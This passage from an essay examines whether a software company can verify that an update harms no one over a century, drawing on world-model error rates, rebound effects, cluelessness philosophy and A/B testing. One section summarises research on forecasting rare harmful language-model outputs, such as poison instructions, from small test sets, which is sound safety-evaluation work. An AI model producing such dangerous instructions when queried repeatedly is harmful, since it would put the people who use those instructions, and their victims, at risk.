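Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how a model's errors weaken a guarantee over time. Suppose a verifier proves that the app meets its specification for n steps, relative to the world model, and that the model is wrong with probability at most e at each step. The probability that the app meets its specification in the real world is then at least

**(1 − e)ⁿ**

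With daily steps and e = 0.001, the model is right on 99.9% of days. That would be remarkably good for a model of a billion people, but the guarantee still fades quickly:

| Horizon | Steps | Guaranteed probability |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 365 | 0.69 |
| Ten years | 3,650 | 0.026 |
| One hundred years | 36,500 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

A guarantee of 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ is a lower limit on the chance that the app complies, so the true chance could be anything from there up to certainty. A limit this low means that the proof no longer provides a reason to believe the promise, but it is not a prediction that the app will do harm. Many errors in a model are harmless. For example, a model that wrongly predicts what users have for lunch every day for a century makes about 36,500 errors, which need not hurt anyone.

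To have a 90% chance of complying for a hundred years, the company would need e to be about 0.0000029, or fewer than three errors in a million days. Testing could hardly establish such a low rate. By a common statistical rule, 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than e requires about 3/e days without an error, or roughly 2,800 years in this case.

The guarantee also depends on the length of the steps. If the chance of an error is 0.001 per *year*, the guarantee after a century is 0.90. Which figure applies depends on how often the particular model goes wrong. The formula also takes e to be the chance of an error on a given day if the model has been right on every earlier day. If we know only that the overall chance of an error on each day is at most 0.001, the guarantee for the first year falls to 0.635, and it reaches zero after 1,000 days.

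The company could instead verify the app for a shorter horizon of 30 days at a time, with a guarantee of 0.97, and withdraw it unless a new verification succeeds. That makes sense for software whose effects end when it stops running, such as a heating controller. But if an app has already changed people's habits, or which children they have, withdrawing it does not undo those changes.

### From a data centre to a habitat

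Electricity use is one of the better understood ways that software affects other living things. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity. Its central projection for 2030 was about 945 terawatt-hours. For 2035, its scenarios ranged from about 700 to 1,700 terawatt-hours, so the highest projection for a decade ahead was more than twice the lowest, even though electricity use is a single, carefully metered quantity.

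Suppose the app's servers use 100 gigawatt-hours a year, about 0.02% of the total for data centres. The operator can work this out from its meters by dividing the electricity for shared machines among its customers. But the meters don't show which power stations produced more electricity because of the app, which determines its emissions. These would be 40,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year at a typical 0.4 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, about 100,000 tonnes if a coal-fired power station met the extra demand, and close to zero if a new wind farm did. Analysts choose between these figures using a model of the grid.

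Now suppose the update halves the electricity that each request uses. If the number of requests stayed the same, consumption would fall from 100 to 50 gigawatt-hours. If faster responses lead users to make two and a half times as many requests, consumption rises to 125 gigawatt-hours instead. William Stanley Jevons described this pattern, called a rebound effect, in 1865, after more efficient steam engines had been followed by greater use of coal. Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, apply it to AI and argue that figures for technical efficiency can't show whether AI reduces environmental damage overall. Some rebound effects are indirect. If an app helps people save money on heating and they spend it on a flight, the flight's emissions don't appear in the app's carbon accounts.

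To measure the rebound, the company would need to know how many requests users would have made without the update. It could estimate this over a few weeks by comparing users who have the update with users who don't. Such a comparison would miss changes that affect both groups, such as rival companies building larger data centres to keep up.

The next link is from emissions to habitats. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates that a trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warm the planet by about 0.45°C. Each year, the app's 40,000 tonnes would therefore add about 0.00000002°C. Biologists can measure how far a butterfly's range has moved north, but no instrument could detect the app's share of the movement. Local effects are easier to observe. If a power company floods a valley for a reservoir, biologists can count the frogs before and after and compare the counts with those from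 a similar valley, but they can't determine whether the company would have built the reservoir without the app.

So researchers can measure the app's own effect only as far as the electricity meter. Beyond that, they can measure totals, such as global emissions or the area of a forest, but they need a model to assign part of a total to the app. That's good enough for some purposes, such as setting a carbon tax, which a government could base on the estimated average damage per tonne of emissions. But the company promised that no being would be worse off, and that average doesn't identify any fox or frog that is worse off.

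### How well people have predicted the long run

The best evidence on predicting individual lives comes from the Fragile Families Challenge, which the sociologist Matthew Salganik and many co-authors reported in 2020. The challenge used data from a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families since the birth of a child around 2000. Researchers received almost 13,000 variables about each family, covering the years up to the child's ninth birthday. For half of the families, they also received six outcomes from when the child was 15, including school grades, material hardship and eviction. They had to predict these outcomes for other families.

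The organisers received valid entries from 160 teams, many of which used sophisticated machine learning. They scored the entries on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone. The best entries scored about 0.2 for material hardship and school grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple statistical model with four variables did almost as well.

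More families or better questions might have raised the scores, and some quantities are surely easier to predict than eviction. But the teams had an easier task than the app company does, because they predicted only what would happen over six years in the ordinary course of events, for one species, and did not have to estimate how a child's life would have differed under a different choice.

Countries are more predictable than families in some respects. Philip Tetlock and co-authors (2023) examined forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. They chose these subjects because both change slowly, which gave the forecasters a fair chance. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy declined on both subjects as the forecasts looked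 further ahead, and it declined faster for borders. This is evidence that some 25-year forecasts contain real information, but it doesn't extend easily to software, because an app can gain a billion users in much less than 25 years.

Forecasts about AI have sometimes failed much sooner. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, participants estimated the chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Experts gave it 8.6%, and "superforecasters", who had excellent records in earlier tournaments, gave it 2.3%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Unlikely events sometimes happen, so one question can't show that the forecasters were poor. But anyone predicting in 2022 how people would use software a few years later would have had to rely on similar estimates.

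### The dispute over world models

These difficulties have led to an argument about whether formal guarantees for AI systems are realistic. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a popular software-testing tool, objects that anyone who relies on a world model must show that it matches the world, which may be as hard as showing directly that the system is safe. He would rather developers spent the time asking what could go wrong and why they think it would or wouldn't.

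His main example is a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that machines for making DNA should have to prove that each sequence is safe for humans. He thinks this would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Other critics make the same point by citing the limits of current simulations. In 2022, one of the most detailed simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a bacterium from which scientists had removed many genes. A human body has tens of trillions of much more complicated cells, and harm from a virus may take years to appear.

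Defenders reply that a safety proof doesn't need a simulation of the body. Experts could list the permitted sequences, and the proof would only need to show that the machine makes nothing else. A model could also leave out most of the detail and still be reliable, as long as its errors overstate the danger. For example, showing that none of a virus's proteins can get it into a human cell might be enough to prove that it can't infect anyone. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it wouldn't require predicting how ill a particular patient would become.

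The defenders seem to be right about machines of this kind. The list of permitted sequences replaces an impossible question about biology with a manageable one about a machine, although the experts who write the list still have to judge which sequences are safe. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose different methods for different systems. They note that engineers have built adequate models by hand for aircraft controllers, whose surroundings are well understood, but that this may be impossible for systems that interact directly with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems. For those, they propose that AI systems help write the models and human experts check them. An app with a billion users interacts with all three, and the experts would have little to check the model against when it predicts effects a century away.

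Some defenders add a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches the system to a more cautious mode when the two diverge. This is sensible because the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, though one critic argues that a real guarantee wouldn't need a monitor. A monitor can help only if someone measures the effect early enough to act on it. For example, it couldn't detect that a deer has died, though it could detect that users are opening the app more often than predicted.

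The most important disagreement is about over-approximation, which means including too many possibilities in the model rather than too few. It works when the software limits the outcome whatever people do. If a music app can't play sound above a safe volume, the model can let users listen to anything, at any time, for as long as they like. None of these choices can expose them to sound above that volume, so the verifier can confirm the limit without predicting anyone's behaviour.

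No such limit supports the app company's promise. Suppose the company can say only that the update will change Ana's sleep by somewhere between a loss of 30 minutes and a gain of 20. The update fails because that range includes losses. Even a release that repairs a dangerous fault would fail if it might make anyone lose a little sleep. The company could make the update pass by narrowing the range to a gain of between 0 and 20 minutes, but then it would be assuming what it was supposed to prove, that the update does Ana no harm.

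## Whether unpredictable effects may be left out of the judgement

If the app company can't predict most of what its update will do over a century, it could judge the release by the effects it can predict and ignore the rest. People do this when deciding whether to give a stranger directions. Philosophers disagree about whether it is justified, and have discussed it mainly as a problem for consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences.

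### Lenman's argument

The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that consequentialism can't guide anyone, because we are clueless about nearly all the consequences of what we do. Many actions affect who is born, and so lead to everything those people and their descendants do. The consequences we can foresee are "a drop in the ocean" by comparison, as MIT's *Notes on Lenman* put it. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) retells a story about Johann Kühberger, a priest who said that as a boy he had saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube.

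Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), argues that an action's effects on who is born spread over time, rather than dying away like ripples on a pond as earlier philosophers had hoped. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The paralysis argument*, estimate that an action has probably changed a conception once it has altered 700,000 days of people's lives, even slightly. A software update that alters one day for each of a billion users alters more than 1,400 times that many days.

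Greaves also denies that good and bad effects cancel out. If a million effects are each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of welfare, the total will on average be about 800 units from zero. An update with a known benefit of ten units would then have only about a 50.4% chance of being better than no update.

### Why unknown effects can cancel in expectation

Greaves nevertheless thinks Lenman's argument fails for effects of this kind, because a decision should depend on expected value. Releasing the update might set off a chain of events that ends in a hurricane, but withholding it might do so too, by an equally plausible chain. If we give the two possibilities the same probability, they add nothing to the difference in expected value. The expected gain from the update is then exactly the ten known units, even though the probability that releasing it actually turns out better is close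 to one half.

This reasoning relies on a principle of indifference, under which we should give possibilities equal probability when we have no more reason to believe one than another. Lenman rejects the principle, and in its general form it does lead to contradictions. If we know nothing about the colour of a book, we could give red a probability of one-half (red or not red) or one-tenth (red or one of nine other colours). Many philosophers have concluded that no version of the principle is true. Greaves replies that the contradictions refute only the unrestricted version. She finds it plausible that we should give heads a probability of one-half when we know nothing else about a coin, and notes that the statistics of medical trials often start from a similar assumption. She thinks the two stories about the hurricane are symmetrical in the same way, so the principle applies to them too.

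Her reply seems right for effects with no known tendency in either direction. A later essay with the same title as Lenman's, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, also accepts it. The essay adds that consequences could still matter even if we couldn't reliably tell which actions have the best ones, though that would save the theory without helping anyone choose what to do.

### A malaria reminder with conflicting side effects

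In other cases, we have some reasons to expect the indirect effects to be good and others to expect them to be bad, and it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness. Her main example is a charity that gives away bed nets to prevent malaria. Charity evaluators count the young children whose lives the nets save, but not the effects of the population becoming larger or smaller as a result.

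The app company could face the same problem. Suppose its update reminds parents to hang a net over their child's bed, and a good trial shows that this will save 1,000 children a year. The indirect effects might include the following:

- **Farmed animals.** The survivors will eat chickens and fish, many of which will have bad lives.
- **Wild animals.** Farmers may clear land to feed the survivors, which would reduce the number of insects. This is good if most insects' lives are bad, and bad if most are good.
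- **Later generations.** A larger population puts more strain on the climate and the soil, but it also contains more inventors, whose discoveries may benefit everyone after them.

Saving lives might not increase the population. Parents tend to have fewer children when they expect them to survive, and Mogensen cites some studies in which the drop in births offsets the lives saved and others in which it doesn't.

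The arguments about inventors and about soil rest on different evidence, so the principle of indifference gives us no reason to treat them as equally strong. The company also can't leave these effects out for being small, since each could be larger than the benefit to the children.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes. A purely simple case is hard to find among the company's decisions. Moving a notification from ten o'clock to eleven changes who meets whom in ways nobody can predict, but it may also lead couples to have slightly fewer children.

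### Two options that cannot be ranked

One response to complex cluelessness is to use imprecise probabilities when the evidence is too thin or conflicting to support a single number. We can represent these with a set of probability functions that each fit the evidence.

For example, let the malaria reminder's direct benefit be 10 units of welfare. Suppose that its indirect effects will be worth either +1,000 or −1,000, and that p is the probability that they are good. The expected value of the release is

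**10 + 1,000p − 1,000(1 − p) = 2,000p − 990**

and the expected value of no release is zero. If the evidence allows any p between 0.4 and 0.6, the results include these:

| p | Expected value of release | Expected value of no release |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −190 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +10 | 0 |
| 0.6 | +210 | 0 |

Mogensen defends the maximality rule, under which we should prefer one option to another only if it has a higher expected value on every probability function in the set. The release has a higher expected value on some functions and a lower one on others, so the rule ranks neither option above the other. The options aren't tied, because a slight improvement to one would break a tie, whereas raising the direct benefit from 10 to 50 still leaves expected values ranging from −150 to +250. The direct benefit would have to exceed 200 before the rule favoured the release.

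Mogensen applies the rule to a choice between two real charities. One distributes bed nets and, by a 2018 estimate, saves a young child's life for about $4,500. The other grants wishes to seriously ill children for about $7,500 each. He argues that a donor who wants only to do the most good need not prefer the bed nets. The direct benefits differ greatly, but either donation might slightly change the risk of human extinction, and by an estimate he cites, reducing that risk by one-millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. Mogensen concedes that he can't prove that a reasonable person's set must include probabilities that favour the wishes. He is inclined to believe that the bed nets are better, but he doesn't know how to defend that belief.

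When releasing and withholding can't be ranked, what the company may do depends on the decision rule, and Greaves compares three. Under the most liberal, which is equivalent to maximality, both options are permissible. Under a stricter rule, an option is permissible only if it is best on every function in the set, so both are forbidden. Under the rule she finds most promising, it is indeterminate whether either is permissible. Depending on the rule, a specification that requires a permissible choice would therefore accept both options, reject both, or leave a verifier without an answer.

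### Objections to imprecise probabilities

The philosopher Adam Elga showed that someone with imprecise probabilities can turn down a guaranteed profit. Suppose the chance of rain could be anything from 0.1 to 0.8. Bet A pays $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains, while bet B pays $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But A's expected value ranges from −$5 to $12.50 and B's from −$7.50 to $10, so the maximality rule allows us to decline each bet. Mogensen accepts that this is a drawback. Someone who keeps the rule but calls declining both bets irrational has to say that a series of reasonable choices can be unreasonable as a whole.

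A more cautious rule is to choose the option with the best worst case. Someone who follows it and thinks ahead will take both bets. But the rule would also stop the company from releasing the malaria reminder, because the worst case of −190 is worse than zero, and it would stop most other actions with uncertain indirect effects.

The limits of the set are also arbitrary. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* points out that there is no sharp boundary between plausible and implausible probabilities, so a slightly different boundary could change the verdict. In the example, the release would be better for every value of p in the set if the lowest were 0.5 instead of 0.4, and the company would have trouble justifying either limit.

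Others would keep a single probability. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, treats complex cluelessness as a sign that our probabilities are fragile, meaning that further evidence or thought could easily change them. The company might settle on 0.52, which gives the release an expected value of +50, while recognising that its figure could be very different next year. This approach allows a decision and shows where research would help. By contrast, *Should you go with your best guess?* argues that rationality doesn't require determinate beliefs, and that we may have no reason to consider an action good, bad or exactly neutral in the long run. Trammell (2019), in *Simplifying cluelessness*, describes the problem without using imprecise probabilities, so rejecting them may not remove the problem.

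Greaves herself questions how much this matters. Choosing a job or deciding whether to have children also involves conflicting reasons that nobody knows how to weigh, and most people choose without feeling paralysed. That is a good reason for the company not to stop work altogether, but it doesn't support a promise, because with p at 0.52 there is a 48% chance that the malaria reminder makes things worse overall.

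### Considerations nobody has thought of

A set of probabilities still covers only the possibilities that someone has listed. *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal cluelessness* argues that Mogensen understates our uncertainty by leaving out considerations that nobody has discovered yet, a problem philosophers call unawareness. Anthony DiGiovanni argued in a series of essays in 2025 that we are unaware of many possible consequences of our actions and know others only in rough outline. He concluded that the long-run expected values of our options are too indeterminate to compare.

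Past discoveries of new considerations weaken the argument that undiscovered ones should cancel in expectation. The argument is that if we have no idea what they are, they seem as likely to favour the release as to count against it. But suppose someone worked out the effects of clearing a field before considering that insects might suffer. That consideration could outweigh everything already in the calculation, and people still disagree about whether it counts for or against clearing the field.

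People disagree about whether not knowing if unpredictable effects will help or harm justifies treating their average as exactly zero. If it does, unawareness doesn't change what the company should do. Otherwise, the company still has to deal with the "something else" event, whose effects nobody could put a range on.

### How long an effect lasts

Whether unpredictable effects may be left out would matter less if the effects of a choice soon disappeared. Tarsney (2023), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, models how quickly this might happen. Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions affect the very distant future. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would provide 10,000 extra years of healthy life. Research on preventing pandemics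 would slightly reduce the chance of a catastrophe that ends or permanently damages civilisation.

The research makes a lasting difference only if nothing later cancels it. Civilisation might survive this century's pandemics and then perish in a war, or it might recover from a collapse that the research failed to prevent. Tarsney calls these "exogenous nullifying events". In simplified form, the expected value of the research is

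**EV = q ∫ v(t) · e^(−rt) dt**

where the integral runs from now until civilisation's latest possible end. Here q is the chance that the research makes the difference, v(t) is the value of civilisation per year at time t, and r is the yearly rate of nullifying events. The factor e^(−rt) is the probability that none has happened by time t.

If v stays constant and the latest possible end is very far away, the formula reduces to qv/r. For example, if q is one in ten billion and v is ten billion healthy years per year, then qv is 1.

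| Yearly rate of nullifying events | Average wait for one | Expected value of research, in healthy years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 years | 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 years | 10,000 |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 years | 100,000 |

The health programmes do better in the first row, equally well in the second and worse in the third. In Tarsney's other model, civilisation spreads through space, so its value grows with the cube of time. The expected value is then proportional to 1/r⁴, so dividing r by ten multiplies it by 10,000 instead of 10.

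Uncertainty about r tends to favour the research. If there is a 90% chance that r is 0.001 and a 10% chance that it is 0.00001, the research produces an average of 10,900 healthy years. This is more than the health programmes' average, even though the programmes will probably do more good. Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism looks robust for people who simply maximise expected value, but that on some plausible assumptions it depends on minuscule probabilities of enormous benefits.

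The company could use the same idea to justify its horizon. If an effect has a constant yearly value until something cancels it, and the yearly rate of cancellation is r, the share of its expected total that falls after T years is e^(−rT). For a habit that users drop at a rate of 10% a year, only about 0.005% falls after the first hundred years, so the company can safely ignore the rest. At 1% a year, the share is 37%. Changes in who is born don't fade like this. Tarsney's comparison also assumes we know the research has a good effect. For the malaria reminder, a low r would make the indirect effects more important, but we still wouldn't know whether they were good.

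### A ban on doing harm

Lenman presented cluelessness as an argument against consequentialism, but it may also be a problem for other moral theories. Many of them include a constraint against doing harm. Under this constraint, doing harm is worse than allowing an equal harm, and a benefit to one person doesn't make up for an equal harm to another. In a case from the philosopher Philippa Foot, a driver can reach five drowning people in time only by running over someone on a narrow path. Most people think the driver must not do it.

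MacAskill and Mogensen argue that this constraint makes the problem worse. They imagine a box containing a pair of enchanted dice. If you shake the box, you gain a dollar, and the roll either saves or kills a stranger, with roughly equal chances. A consequentialist could shake the box, since the expected deaths and rescues cancel. Under the constraint, the chance of saving someone doesn't make up for the chance of killing someone, so you must leave the box alone.

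Driving to the supermarket also delays other people by seconds, which changes who is born and so who later drives. MacAskill and Mogensen report that the average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime and that three in every thousand accidents are fatal. At that rate, a hundred extra motorists will have about one fatal accident. Each trip may therefore cause many deaths and prevent about as many. If harms count for more than benefits, we should do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen compare this with Jain ethics, in which the ideal death is to sit still until one starves, so as to harm no living being. They regard the conclusion as absurd and treat it as a problem for the constraint.

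Richens and colleagues proposed a harm-averse rule that subtracts λ times the expected harm from expected utility. It runs into the same difficulty when one adds up harm over a population. Suppose an update has a known benefit of 10 units, and its unknown effects add 1,000 units of expected harm and 1,000 of expected benefit. Not releasing the update scores zero. Releasing it scores 10 if λ is zero, but less than zero if λ is above 0.01. The unknown effects cancel out only if harm and benefit have equal weight, and a company that gives harm 2% more weight would have to withhold the update.

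The company's formula goes further and gives no weight to benefits to others. A single extra road accident violates it, as does a single deer killed by a diverted storm, so practically no release can satisfy it, whether or not anyone could verify it. Withholding the update satisfies the formula only because the company chose "no release" as the baseline. If the baseline were the release, withholding would violate the formula by leading to accidents that the release would have prevented.

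### Foreseeability, intention and other people's choices

Lenman himself thinks that effects don't count morally if even an ideally conscientious person couldn't foresee them. MacAskill and Mogensen ask what "foresee" means here. If it meant knowing that the harm will happen, we could take reckless risks with other people's lives. If it meant that the harm's probability exceeds some fixed threshold, we could ignore a risk of killing a million people whenever we could ignore an equally small risk of killing one. With a threshold of one in a million, the app company could disregard a risk of one in two million to each user, even though it would expect 500 victims. The threshold therefore has to fall as the stakes rise, which means weighing probabilities against stakes again. The company can also foresee that its update will lead to some deaths, even though it doesn't know who will die or how.

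Another reply is that the company doesn't intend any accidents, and according to the doctrine of double effect, it can be permissible to cause harm as a side effect when it would be wrong to cause the same harm on purpose. But Foot's driver doesn't intend the death of the person on the path either. The doctrine also usually requires the good achieved to be in proportion to the harm, and a slightly better app is not in proportion to thousands of deaths. A ban on intended harm alone would be easy to satisfy, and it would allow the company to release an update that it knew would ruin people's sleep.

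Most of the harm will result from other people's choices, such as a driver's decision to look at a phone, so perhaps the company only enables it. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with the case of a trader who sells weapons to a dictator, knowing that the dictator will use them on civilians and could buy them elsewhere. The trader does wrong even though somebody else does the killing, so another person's choice doesn't always remove responsibility. But the trader knows how the weapons will be used, and it is less clear that someone who delays traffic by a second is responsible for a murder by a person born as a result. The reply also doesn't cover storms, which harm people and deer without anyone choosing anything.

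Doing nothing might also count as doing harm. If an earthquake throws you on top of someone and you lie there until she suffocates, you have not merely let her die. MacAskill and Mogensen think such cases are exceptions, though they aren't certain. Their preferred solution is to accept a demanding duty to improve the very long-run future, because the benefits of doing so could outweigh the constraint against doing harm. To act on that duty, the company would need to know which of its projects improve the distant future, and in his other paper Mogensen doubts that anyone has good evidence of that.

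### A promise about expected welfare

The reply that would help the company most is that an action is acceptable if it makes nobody worse off *in expectation*. For each person alive today, the accidents that the update might cause are matched by accidents that it might prevent. The company could rewrite its formula accordingly, with E for expected value:

**For every i in B and every t from 0 to T: E[W(i, t | release)] ≥ E[W(i, t | no release)]**

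The formula now leaves out effects with no known tendency, so an update that changes the path of every storm can satisfy it. It includes the known effect of late notifications on Ana's sleep. It still can't cover beings who will exist under only one of the options.

MacAskill and Mogensen reject this reply because of an example from the philosopher Frances Kamm. A town can buy an ambulance programmed to run over a pedestrian whenever that would save more people on board. Everyone in the town has a better chance of survival with the ambulance than without it, but buying it still seems wrong. The example shows that good odds for everyone are not always enough. But the town knows exactly how the ambulance will kill people, whereas the app company has no such knowledge about storms. The company could keep the promise about expected welfare and separately rule out the ways of causing harm that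 it has identified.

If there are reasons to expect both harm and benefit from an effect, it stays in the formula. If the malaria reminder leads a village to grow, a nearby deer may lose woodland but gain crops to eat and face fewer wolves. When the company has only a range of probabilities for these effects, the inequality for that deer can hold at one end of the range and fail at the other.

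## What tests before release can and cannot show

To promise that nobody will be worse off in expectation, the company has to know which effects its update tends to have. Before release, it learns most of this from tests, such as trying the update on volunteers, giving it to a small share of its users, or asking people what might go wrong.

### No cases among a thousand testers

Suppose 1,000 people test the update for a month and none of them has a seizure. Seizures may still occur among a billion users. If each person's chance of a seizure is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none among n testers is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the test is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

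**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n**

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this formula to surgeons who report a series of operations without complications. The formula works for n above 30.

| Testers, none with the harm | 95% upper limit on the rate | Cases among a billion users at that rate |
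|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1 |

To rule out a harm that affects one user in a million, the company would need about three million testers without a single case. A test with 1,000 people has only a 0.1% chance of finding a case. For the last row, the company would need more testers than the app has users.

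The formula also works only if the harm hardly ever happens without the app, or if a doctor can trace each case to it. Bad sleep meets neither condition. Suppose 10% of people sleep badly in any month, and the update raises this to 10.1%, which adds a million bad sleepers among a billion users. The company has to compare people who have the update with people who don't, and it needs about 1.4 million people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If the update makes only one extra person in a million sleep badly, it needs about 1.4 trillion in each group.

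### Forecasting rare failures of a chatbot

Developers of language models have the same problem of scale, since a popular model answers billions of queries a day and a typical safety test contains hundreds or thousands. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a partial solution. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a query it refuses on the first try might produce dangerous instructions on the ten-thousandth. Each query therefore has an "elicitation probability", the chance that a single answer to it contains the unwanted behaviour. Developers can measure this probability even if no answer in the original test was harmful, and then study how the highest probabilities grow as they test more queries.

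Suppose that the most dangerous 1% of test queries each have at least a 1-in-10⁶ chance of producing instructions for a poison, and the most dangerous 0.1% have at least a 1-in-10⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, it will be about 1.8 for the most dangerous query in 100,000, a chance of about 1.7%. The developer can forecast this risk from 1,000 queries, even though all of them may have received safe answers.

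Jones and colleagues tested whether a small set of queries could be used to forecast risk across a much larger one. The queries asked how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% were that close. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it may be good enough for a developer to see that a model needs more work.

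The method requires test queries that resemble the ones people will send. Jones and colleagues note that data from a trial with real users can help, but not if people's queries change later. The method also requires a quick way to recognise the unwanted behaviour in an answer, and the ability to send the same query repeatedly. The company can do both for a recipe that contains poison, but it can't rerun the same night of Ana's life 10,000 times to see how often a notification ruins it.

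### A/B tests and users who affect one another

Most software companies use A/B tests to find out how an update changes people's behaviour. The company randomly assigns some users to the old version (A) and others to the new one (B), then compares the groups' average behaviour. Random assignment should make the two groups otherwise alike, and a large enough test can reveal very small average effects. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, who ran such tests at Google, list three limitations in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015). It's hard to find a measure that captures what "works well" means, changes in behaviour can take months while a typical test lasts days, and a test that assigns users can't measure effects on anyone else, such as advertisers.

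The comparison can fail even for users if they affect one another, which statisticians call interference. Suppose an update leads people to send more messages at night, and the messages wake recipients whether or not they have the update. A user's chance of sleeping badly is 20% if none of their friends have the update and 30% if all of them do. In a test that gives the update to a random half of users, about half of everyone's friends have it, so about 25% of people in both groups sleep badly. The company would see no difference between the groups and release the update, and 100 million more of its billion users would sleep badly.

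Interference can also make an update look better than it is. If a dating app shows the profiles of people in group B first, they will get more dates, but most of those dates would otherwise have gone to people in group A. The advantage disappears once everyone has the new version.

One remedy is to assign each town a single version, so that most of a user's friends have the same one. The company can then also measure some effects on people who don't use the app, such as differences in road accidents between the two sets of towns. But comparing 40 towns is much less precise than comparing 40 million users, and people have friends in other towns. The test also can't separate the two versions' effects on a fish farm on another continent that supplies all 40 towns.

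### How Google measured a slow effect

In their research on "ads blindness" at Google, Hohnhold and colleagues measured an effect that most A/B tests miss. People who see many poor adverts gradually learn to ignore adverts, and people who see good ones may learn to pay more attention. Simply running a test for longer didn't isolate this learning, because a change to the adverts also affects clicks immediately. That immediate effect varies with the season and with other updates, and the variations can be larger than the effect of learning.

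Their solution was to add a "post-period", in which both groups get the same version after group B has had the new one for some months. Both groups then see the same kind of adverts, so any remaining difference in how often they click must come from their earlier experience.

A post-period gives no results until the test is over, so the experimenters added another comparison. Every day, they gave the new version to a fresh random sample of browsers that normally got the old one, and compared this sample with the browsers that had had the new version all along. (The tests identified browsers by cookies, small files that websites store in them.) For example, if the fresh sample clicks on 10% of adverts on day 60 and the long-exposed group clicks on 9.5%, people have learned to click 5% less often.

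Hohnhold and colleagues used this to follow ten changes to the number and ranking of adverts. In each case, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve. If, for illustration, half of such a change takes 60 days, about 15% of it will have happened after two weeks and about 65% after three months.

The main cause was the quality of the adverts people had seen or clicked on before. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) describes a model that uses that quality to predict the long-term effect of a change from measurements available in a short test. Google changed how it ranks adverts as a result. Over two years it cut the number of adverts in its mobile search results by about half, whereas short tests alone might have supported showing more.

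This success depended on favourable conditions. Google could count clicks exactly, had an enormous number of users, and could switch adverts off and on again. Even so, each study usually took about three months, so the team had few data points for its model. Changes to the page layout were also much harder to predict than changes to the adverts. The app company's promise covers a period 400 times as long as one of these studies, and people who click on more adverts aren't necessarily better off.

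Researchers at Microsoft proposed a simpler method in *Novelty and Primacy* (2021). It compares the gap between the groups early in a test with the gap later. If group B uses a feature 6% more than group A in the first week and 2% more in the fourth, the method attributes the fall of four percentage points to users' learning. This needs no extra groups, but it gives the wrong answer if something else, such as a holiday, changes the update's effect over time. Google's team redesigned its experiments because of this problem.

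Some companies also keep a "holdout group" that gets none of the changes they test. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* explains that platforms such as Facebook run thousands of tests a day and use holdouts to measure the combined effect of many changes over a longer period. A holdout could show the app company that 20 updates, each causing a loss too small to detect, had together made users' sleep noticeably worse. But the company would learn this only after nearly everyone had the updates, and interference would still distort the comparison.

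### Early signs of later outcomes

When an effect takes longer to appear than any test lasts, researchers often measure a surrogate outcome, which happens sooner and predicts the effect. Google's model predicted later clicks from the current quality of adverts, a kind of surrogate, and the researchers had long studies to check its predictions against.

A surrogate measure can mislead badly if no one has checked that improving it also improves the outcome it stands for. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because survivors with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs made heartbeats more regular, but in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, more than twice as many patients died on two of the drugs as on a placebo.

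A surrogate is reliable only if it captures every important way in which the product affects the later outcome. Suppose that, among the app's current users, an extra half-hour of sleep a week is associated with a score one point higher on a health scale ten years later. If the update adds that much sleep, the company might predict a gain of one point. But if the update also leads people to exercise less, and this lowers their score by three points, the net effect is a loss of two points. The company can't learn this from data on current users because the old version doesn't affect how much they exercise.

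### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

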